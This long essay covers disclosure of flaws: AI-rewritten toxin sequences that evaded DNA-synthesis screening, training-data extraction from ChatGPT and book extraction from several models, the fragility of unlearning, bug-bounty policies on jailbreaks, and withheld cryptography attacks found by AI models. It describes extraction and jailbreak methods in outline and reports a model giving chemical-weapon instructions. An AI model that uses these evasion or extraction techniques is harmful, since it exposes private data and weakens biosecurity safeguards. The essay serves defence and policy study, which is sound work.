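Biologists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience, which makes the DNA from the sequence they send and ships it within days. Careful companies first check who the customer is and compare the sequence with a database of known toxins and pathogens. If they find a resemblance, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, according to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Checking orders is useful because a toxin designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

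A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids, which allows

20³⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁹⁰

different chains. Nearly all of these would be useless, but quite different chains can fold into almost the same shape and may do the same job. No database could list every version of a toxin that might work.

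Screening software looks for similarity to known sequences and does not require an exact match. It works somewhat like a plagiarism checker, which catches an essay copied with a few changed words but may miss one paraphrased throughout. AI design tools can paraphrase a protein in this sense, by proposing new sequences that should fold into the same shape.

The companies had faced a milder form of this problem before. Many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and biologists began changing the sequences so that cells would produce proteins more efficiently. Companies that had compared only DNA then had to compare the resulting proteins too, study co-author Tessa Alexanian recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast.

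### Testing the software before and after the repair

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. At his request, Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the toxin ricin. Twist and another large manufacturer, Integrated DNA Technologies, checked these sequences with their screening software, which let them through, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

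*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the full study, which covered 72 proteins of concern, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The team made a few hundred to a couple of thousand variants of each protein, roughly 70,000 in all. The developers of four screening tools then tested whether their software flagged the variants.

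Nobody made any of the dangerous proteins, so the study could only predict which variants would work. The researchers used software to predict each variant's shape, and judged a variant more likely to work if the prediction looked reliable and the shape was close to the original's. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, acknowledged at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that it is hard to know when a design is a real threat, because researchers can't make such proteins to find out whether they would be good weapons.

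Before the repair, results varied widely between tools, and in some cases the software flagged hardly any of the variants judged more likely to work. After the repair, the four tools caught 97% of those variants on average, the team reported in a December 2024 preprint (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*). Each repaired tool still missed a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

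The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, because many variants that pass may not work as toxins, and a buyer who ordered several to find out would risk a flag on each one. The 97% also leaves out every variant that the researchers predicted was unlikely to work. If some of those do work, the true rate could be higher or lower.

*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* describes laboratory tests of harmless proteins rewritten with AI tools. The results suggested that the tools might not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein functional. However, harmless proteins may not behave exactly like toxins, and the design tools keep improving.

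In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the repaired software could recognise short pieces of the rewritten genes. Two of the four tools did well without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better. The team still expects screening by similarity to become less effective as AI tools learn to design working proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. As of July 2026, no such software was ready for use.

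### From the first warning to publication

In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. After the test at the two manufacturers, the researchers shared their findings with a few trusted people, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the problem the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix.

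Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a group modelled on the emergency teams that respond to software flaws. Its members had to decide whom they could safely tell. Jake Beal, who worked on screening software at the technology company RTX BBN, argued that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included. Telling them revealed little, and they could help fix the screening software.

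Wittmann remembers that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The first fix apparently dealt with ricin, and the team then had to check whether the same changes worked for other proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the confidential work took ten months. Around July 2024 the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. The consortium is an association of DNA companies that now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

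The rest of the delay came mostly from deciding what to publish rather than from the repair. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half or more on that decision. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave conflicting advice. Some wanted full openness so that others could build on the work, and some wanted the authors to withhold anything that might help an attacker. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

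The preprint appeared in December 2024 with many details missing. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Horvitz gives a milder account, in which the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details. The team proposed giving approved researchers access to them, and Science agreed. The paper came out on 2 October 2025, 706 days after the internal report and nearly eight times the customary ninety days.

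A long embargo was easier to justify here than it would have been for PHP or Linux, because DNA companies, like online services, can install a fix without their customers' help. But because of the secrecy, companies outside the small group did not know until July 2024 that they needed a better defence, and those outside the consortium may have had to wait for the preprint.

### Who may see the withheld data

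The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, holds the data and manages access to it. Alexanian, its technical lead, explained that the authors sorted the material into three tiers according to how much each item would help an attacker beyond what anyone could already do with public tools.

| Tier | Contents | Why the authors withheld it |
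|---|---|---|
| First | The rewritten protein sequences | An attacker would not have to generate them |
| Second | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | It would save an attacker considerably more work |
| Third | The complete code | An attacker would have the whole process ready to use |

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says the aim is to approve most applicants and have clear grounds for refusing others. Applicants without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one. If IBBIS refuses a request, it gives the applicant its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

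Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The rules also allow wider access to the material when the risk subsides. That might happen if screening no longer relied on sequence similarity, because the withheld results would then describe an obsolete weakness. But the results could remain useful to an attacker for years if some manufacturers kept using the old software.

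As with an embargo, an approved reader could still break the promise and pass on the files.

### One unprotected company is enough

The patch was an update to the screening software. The AI tools used to rewrite the proteins did not change and remained free to download, so the patch protected the public only if manufacturers installed it or their software supplier did so for them.

Proper screening at 99 out of 100 DNA companies gives much weaker protection than patching 99 out of 100 Windows computers against an exploit. A patch protects the computer it is installed on, but a buyer with bad intentions can take a dangerous order to the one company that doesn't screen properly, which puts everyone at risk if the order is filled. Wider screening still helps, because the buyer has to find a careless company and has fewer to choose from.

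Some manufacturers do not screen at all, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Gammack, a DNA company executive, calls screening largely an honour system and says companies that skip the checks may win orders that others refuse. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 manufacturers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, filled a suspicious order from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The test did not involve AI-designed proteins, so the software update alone would not have solved the problem.

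Legislation could reach companies that will not act voluntarily. In an open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, asked Congress to make screening compulsory (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). The letter, which GEN published as *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also covers orders for DNA-making equipment, which a buyer might otherwise use to bypass manufacturers. Gammack supports a bill in Congress that would require companies to screen orders and customers. A US law would not bind a manufacturer that sells only elsewhere, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

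Screening flaws, unlike many software flaws, also tend to affect several products at once. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that this is because the flaws often come from new biological knowledge or from problems in public databases. Telling one developer at a time would leave the others exposed. A consortium that maintains the definition of dangerous sequences has coordinated responses to the Microsoft study and one other, and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate future ones.

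### Objections to withholding the data

Readers of the Science paper need IBBIS's approval to check its results fully. This matters more than usual because some of the authors work for companies that make or use screening software, and they were measuring how well their own repairs worked. Alexanian is both an author and a senior member of IBBIS, so a critic would have to request the data from an organisation with an interest in the study. The expert committee and the promise to explain refusals reduce this problem, but an independent replication would be better evidence. The 2026 follow-up was not independent, since all twelve original authors took part.

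The authors reply that legitimate researchers can get what they need, and that the published paper contains much more information than the preprint. Alexanian said that biologists had found the study more convincing than earlier warnings about AI, many of which contained little data. Horvitz told The Tech that the aim was to prevent bad actors from replicating the designs. His answer is a fair one to people who want the data on a public website, but it doesn't settle whether the right people will get access.

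Access could be unequal even if the rules are the same for everyone. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, raised this at the National Academies workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design such systems. IBBIS is willing to consider people without an institution, which should help. A researcher at a little-known university may still find it harder to convince a committee than someone from a famous one, and might not apply.

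Somebody could also repeat the work without asking anyone, since the AI tools are public. The authors accept this, so they withheld only what would save an attacker meaningful effort. The case for withholding is strongest for the finished code and the list of designs that the screening software missed, and weaker for the basic idea that AI can disguise a protein, which they published and which anyone who knew both fields might have thought of.

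Some critics would put the effort elsewhere. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, told eWeek that AI design tools should have built-in safeguards. Wittmann is more sceptical of controls inside the models, because the same abilities can be used for medicine or harm, and prefers several safeguards between design and use. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, thought that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes. Screening would probably do little against a government that can make its own DNA, but that hardly justifies letting everyone else order DNA without screening.

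### A proposal to restrict pathogen data

Tiered access to one study's results does not stop people from building more capable tools. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, also published in Science, proposed restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that developers could use to train AI models. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the restrictions would cover data that could teach a model to make viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity and treatment. Controls would be stricter for more dangerous data, just as laboratories need greater security for more dangerous microbes.

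Supporters compare the idea to the rules for medical records, which researchers can often study after applying for permission. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the paper, said that legitimate researchers should have the data but that nobody should post it "where no one can track who downloads it", according to Newsmax. Pannu is more concerned about biological models than about today's chatbots. Some developers already leave virus data out of training, but other people can download the model and add the data if it is public.

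The proposal mainly covers new data, which is practical because nobody could recall data that people have already downloaded. The benefits would therefore come slowly, as new research makes the old data less important.

Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether an AI model would need specific data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain or could do so from data on viruses in general. If it needs the flu data, a narrow restriction on data could be effective with little harm to science, but if general data is enough, the restriction would have to be so broad that it would obstruct work on vaccines and treatments. Pannu agrees that experts have no settled list of dangerous datasets, but argues for precautions anyway because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do.

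In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes controlling access to the tools as well. The two approaches could support each other, since limiting access to a model does little if anyone can build an equivalent from public data.

### Publishing AI-designed viruses

By contrast, researchers who used AI to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, posted their work as a preprint in September 2025, almost a year before Science published it in August 2026. Anyone could read about the method during that time, so when the journal version appeared, it was too late for an editor to move the details into a system like IBBIS's.

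The researchers had reduced the risk earlier by choosing to make viruses that infect only the bacterium E. coli and are more than 90% similar to natural ones. One of the AI models they used was Evo 2, whose developers had removed viruses of humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Evo 2 did poorly when tested on proteins from human viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*.

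But Pappas reports that the model used to design the viruses is open, and that others have already trained it further for different tasks. Someone could try to add the missing virus data through further training. A developer who releases a model in stages, as some have done with language models, can stop if problems appear. Once a model is open, its developer can't control the copies, just as Meta couldn't control copies of the leaked LLaMA weights.

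Leaving out data also has drawbacks. The AI company EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its protein model ESM3. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that this preserved most of the model's usefulness but made it worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would thrive. Researchers who develop vaccines and treatments need those abilities.

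These precautions were largely voluntary. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who supports restricting pathogen data, urged great caution about extending the bacteriophage work to viruses that infect more complex life, and opposed doing so before safeguards were in place. A journal can require safeguards only from researchers who want to publish in it. Anthony Gitter, who studies computational biology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the workshop that many developers of biological AI tools do not care about journals and post their models and results online.

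## Extracted training data, 2023: reporting a flaw in an AI model

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely. By the end of the month Nasr and colleagues had found they could make it repeat passages from its training data, including strangers' phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI, waited ninety days and published their findings. OpenAI responded with a better filter, much as the DNA companies did, and nothing suggests that it removed the memorised passages from the model.

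### What came out of ChatGPT

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the web. It mostly picks up general patterns, but it also memorises some passages word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT for $200 in fees. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays.

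Language models also generate fake but plausible phone numbers, so the researchers had to show that these were real. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row (words or pieces of words) matched it exactly. To see how long a coincidental match could be, they compared recent news articles with older web text. Apart from quotations, they found no match longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. The method missed many matches. Of 494 outputs, they found 150 by searching the web by hand but only 70 in their own collection. They guessed that ChatGPT had memorised about a gigabyte of text or more, though they based this on a different model's behaviour.

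The check could confirm only text that was already on the web, so somebody had published the personal details it identified. But a person who takes down a web page expects its details to become harder to find, and a model that has memorised the page can keep repeating them.

Ordinary tests had made ChatGPT look unusually safe. In one such test, copied passages made up 0.02% of its output, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model with less training as a chat assistant. The researchers then took 1,000 passages that they knew ChatGPT had memorised and tested both models on them in the ordinary way. ChatGPT reproduced 3.5% and the related model 75%. ChatGPT's training as an assistant had evidently hidden the passages without removing them.

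### Ninety days and a filter

According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own account, they first noticed the flaw on 11 July while working on another paper. On 31 July they found that long stretches of ChatGPT's output matched a public dataset, and understood what they had discovered. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, ninety days later. A short warning on 31 July would have given OpenAI another month before publication.

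In early August, several other people independently found the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly. According to Nasr and colleagues, none of them realised that the output was training data. So the behaviour was already public during the embargo, and an attacker who read about it might have recognised the output as training data.

SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked after the researchers notified OpenAI. According to Breitenbach and Wood's *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), OpenAI had a filter in place by November 2023. They write that they found it incomplete and reported this on 24 January 2024, and that OpenAI had widened it by 29 January. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms of service. A rule like this gives the company grounds to close an attacker's account, but it can also worry researchers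 who want to test the filter.

Publishing was reasonable even though the underlying problem remained. OpenAI had had time to block the known attack, and other companies needed to learn that the usual tests could miss memorised text.

### How flaws in models differ from flaws in software

A programmer could repair the library program described earlier by adding a few lines, but a language model has no single line that contains a memorised phone number. What the model has learned is spread across billions of weights, each of which can affect its answers on many subjects.

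*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. The exploit was a particular kind of request, and the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised training text and that a user could push it out of its normal behaviour. A filter that blocks the request mitigates the vulnerability but does not fix it, since another request may get around the filter.

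Later work supports this. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, describe two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant and recover thousands of training examples. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested models from four companies in August and September 2025. In their best runs they recovered this much of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word:

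| Model | Company | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

The table shows the most striking results. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards.

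Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the report. When the ninety days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published anyway. That decision is easier to defend when the procedure extracts the text of novels than it would be if it extracted instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

The study by Nasr and colleagues also shows how one weakness can affect several companies. Developers train their models in similar ways and on overlapping web text, so the models can have similar flaws even if the developers share no code. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other company's product that the researchers tried, but every model they examined had memorised some of its training data.

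People could download some of those models, including LLaMA and Mistral, and run them themselves. As with the leaked LLaMA weights, a developer can't correct the copies that people already have. Most Windows users want a patch because it protects them, but someone who wants to extract memorised text from a downloaded model has good reason to keep the old version.

### Making a trained model forget

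Suppose someone publishes a dangerous document by mistake and deletes it a month later, after an AI company has trained a model on it. The most reliable remedy is to remove the document from the training data and train a new model from scratch. But one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). The company would also have to find every copy and close paraphrase of the document, or the new model might learn the same thing again. A leaked key requires none of this because its owner can cancel it.

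Companies may also face legal pressure to remove text. Ahmed and colleagues mention a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. If that ruling stands, blocking the model's output may not satisfy a copyright owner.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the result of retraining with much less computation. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success as behaving like a model that never had the text. Researchers start with one set of examples the model should forget and another it should retain. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more likely. One method reverses this adjustment for the first set while continuing ordinary training on the second. Other methods disrupt the internal activity that the unwanted text produces in the model.

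Unlearning can stop a model from answering questions about a subject while leaving much of the knowledge in place. A little more training often brings the knowledge back. How often depends on the unlearning method, the new training text and how long the training lasts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind, including unlearning, within several hundred training steps or fewer. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights, and training a large model from scratch takes vastly more of them.

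*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten text after further training on harmless data that did not contain it. So a customer who adapts a model for ordinary office work could unintentionally restore what the developer had tried to remove.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that models lost harmless knowledge about both related and apparently unrelated subjects, and that standard tests did not reveal the loss. A company could therefore believe it had cleanly removed one dangerous subject when it had worsened the model's answers on other subjects and left the dangerous knowledge recoverable.

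Unlearning methods are still improving. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a new one but warns that passing current tests does not prove that nobody can ever recover the information. It recommends combining unlearning with careful selection of training data and control over who can use the model.

### Leaving the text out from the start

Some developers filter dangerous text out before training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on fairly small models with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. One version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

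The researchers tested what the models had learned with biology questions that are related to dangerous work but not dangerous themselves. One sample question concerns mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, the kind of detail that the journals decided to publish in 2012. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched unfiltered models on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the older safeguards withstood.

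That amount of text was only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens the models had originally trained on, so someone with more data and computing power might still succeed. A filtered model could also use the missing information if a user supplied it, for instance through a search tool, which is easier than retraining the model. Adding another safeguard helped, but none of the combinations tested withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. Removing a document from a model's training data therefore achieves much less if the document is still online.

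Filters can remove passages as well as whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With whole documents removed, the largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, and removing individual tokens instead lowered that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

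However, no filter catches everything. In *DETER* (2026), the filter setting that best balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. *DETER* used a stricter setting, which removed a fifth of all the text. A developer would probably accept that loss only to guard against a very serious danger.

Filtering also comes too late for any model that has already learned the text. If whoever published the document by mistake quickly told AI companies, the companies could leave it out of the training data for their next models. But the warning would have to describe the document well enough for each company to find it, and would draw more people's attention to it.

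### What AI companies will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel where a researcher could report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the companies that supply the underlying models, only 8% lacked a channel.

Many policies also exclude the flaws that are peculiar to AI. This table gives the number of policies that accepted or excluded some of the main types:

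| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Stealing a model or its design | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

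The numbers are small because most policies don't mention these flaws. Extracted training data would probably count as data leakage, but a company could classify the 2023 attack as a jailbreak and refuse the report.

Companies give several reasons for the exclusions. Google says that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing them all may be impossible. OpenAI says that some problems with models can't be fixed directly, and Meta excludes problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently. Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with no measurable effect on security.

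Some of these are good reasons. A security team that has to investigate every false or offensive answer will have less time for stolen passwords, and the same request can produce a different answer each time. Google's point about the user's own session is weaker, because the 2023 attack took place entirely in the attacker's session but exposed other people's phone numbers. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon also harms people who have never used the model.

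Google also says that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several fields. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The ChatGPT case partly supports both sides, since OpenAI widened its filter within five days of a report but other ways of extracting text remained. Even if a permanent fix is slow, that is a poor reason to refuse reports, because the company can block the known attack in the meantime.

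### Legal risks for researchers

To test a model's safeguards, researchers often have to ask for things that the company's terms forbid. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the rest. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if a policy excludes jailbreaks, the promise may not clearly cover someone who reports one.

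Keeping evidence of some flaws can be a crime. For example, a researcher who shows that an image model will produce child sexual abuse material may break the law by possessing the image or attaching it to a report. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned about this.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher must first gain admission to the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not discuss a flaw elsewhere without permission, even after the company has repaired it. Such an agreement resembles an embargo with no end date, and it may prevent the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

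In 2026 Anthropic set up a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, and can tell other affected companies and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic did this because of pressure from the US government, and would like the same rules for jailbreaks that help with weapons. The case for secrecy is stronger there, since a chemical recipe stays useful after a company repairs its model. That is a reason to withhold the model's answers and the full prompts, but researchers could still disclose that the safeguard failed and how long the repair took.

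Some companies may not want to know about flaws in their models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies fear creating records that could help someone sue them for negligence. But one unanswered email can't establish that motive, since an overworked team could have missed the message.

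### Sending one report to several companies

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting flaws that affect several developers. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many forms had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the user accessed it, although the developers said they needed those details to find the flaw.

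FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs reports about such material to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the answers determine the remaining questions, only a few of which are compulsory. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the model involved, and the reporter decides whether to send them the report or just download it.

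This saves the reporter from filling in a separate form for every company. The tool does not keep reports by default, so there is no central store for attackers to steal. But it can't make companies read the reports, and sending a report to many organisations increases the chance of a leak, as the PHP developers discovered. For a serious flaw that nobody has yet blocked, a reporter may do better to tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC and let it decide whom to include. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

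In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four changes that companies could make immediately. They want non-disclosure agreements to protect harmful details but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. The agreements would also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. The other three proposals are for developers to publish the standards by which they judge a jailbreak's severity, accept reports all year, and regularly share information about attacks and defences with one another.

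They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would check who is submitting a report, assess the flaw and notify all affected companies together under a limited embargo. It would pay researchers from a fund financed by the companies and publish how quickly each company fixed its flaws. Both writers have a stake in the proposal, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But companies that assess their own flaws have an even clearer reason to understate them.

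A clearinghouse would need to define a finished repair differently from software companies. If it ended every embargo once a company had blocked the reported prompt, the published details could help attackers find a variation that still worked. If it waited until the company had removed the cause, some embargoes might never end. It could instead disclose a flaw's existence and severity after a fixed period, and keep the working prompts private while variations still succeeded.

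## Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026: AI labs withhold a method

In late 2026 AI companies published one set of findings that weaken cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and withheld the methods behind another. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one of which described a theoretical attack on a new generation of encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet, and said they would keep their methods secret. Like Microsoft's DNA screening team, the companies warned the government privately first. The DNA companies had updated their software within months, but removing a mathematical weakness from the world's computers takes years.

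### What the lattice papers found

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve methods depend on a different problem and need shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one.

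Post-quantum cryptography replaces these with problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with the right private description of the grid but hard with only the public one. NIST's standards use structured lattices, which follow extra algebraic rules that make the standards faster but might also help an attacker.

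An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes its running time as quasi-polynomial, which means that the work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the lattice gets larger. The simplest formula of this kind, for a lattice component of size n, is

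n^(log₂ n) = 2^((log₂ n)²).

This gives 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024. If the work instead doubled each time n rose by one, it would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. So making the lattice four times larger adds far less security against the first kind of attack.

The formula leaves out constants, which are enormous in the real attack. The review group calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. (NPR gave this figure as a number of quantum bits, apparently by mistake.) Older attacks need far less computation but are still out of reach. The stronger versions of NIST's standards also use more components while keeping n at 256, so an attack that gains its advantage as n grows does not threaten them directly.

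The group expected the attack to improve soon. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said Anthropic's estimate of the number of operations required had fallen from about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026). Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

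Publishing was easy to defend, because nobody could use the attack and many organisations had yet to choose which post-quantum systems to buy. Anthropic had done something similar that summer with HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used. In June it told HAWK's designers about an attack that its Mythos model had found, and it later published the attack in coordination with them. The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The two larger versions remained impractical to attack, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear whether NIST or the designers would change the scheme. If the attack had stayed secret, NIST might have made HAWK a standard without knowing about the weakness.

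### How word got out

Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, cryptographers at the Swiss university EPFL, had started an effort to bring AI labs, NIST and academics together. Chiesa was one of the three students the Boston court silenced in 2008. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT in mid-November, and on 16 November Anthropic sent several cryptographers its results, which numbered roughly 26 by Drake's count. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government and planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November. It moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, then to the following Monday.

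The rumours grew during those five days. On Wednesday Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The next day Nature published a story about a potentially devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (2026). On Friday Aaronson wrote that a coming theoretical breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, but many people had already begun to imagine something worse.

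On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The site listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement on an unnamed subject. Weis then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). By then people were speculating that Anthropic had broken RSA or the cryptography behind Bitcoin. Three reviewers described the actual result to NPR on Monday, hours before Anthropic released it (NPR, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

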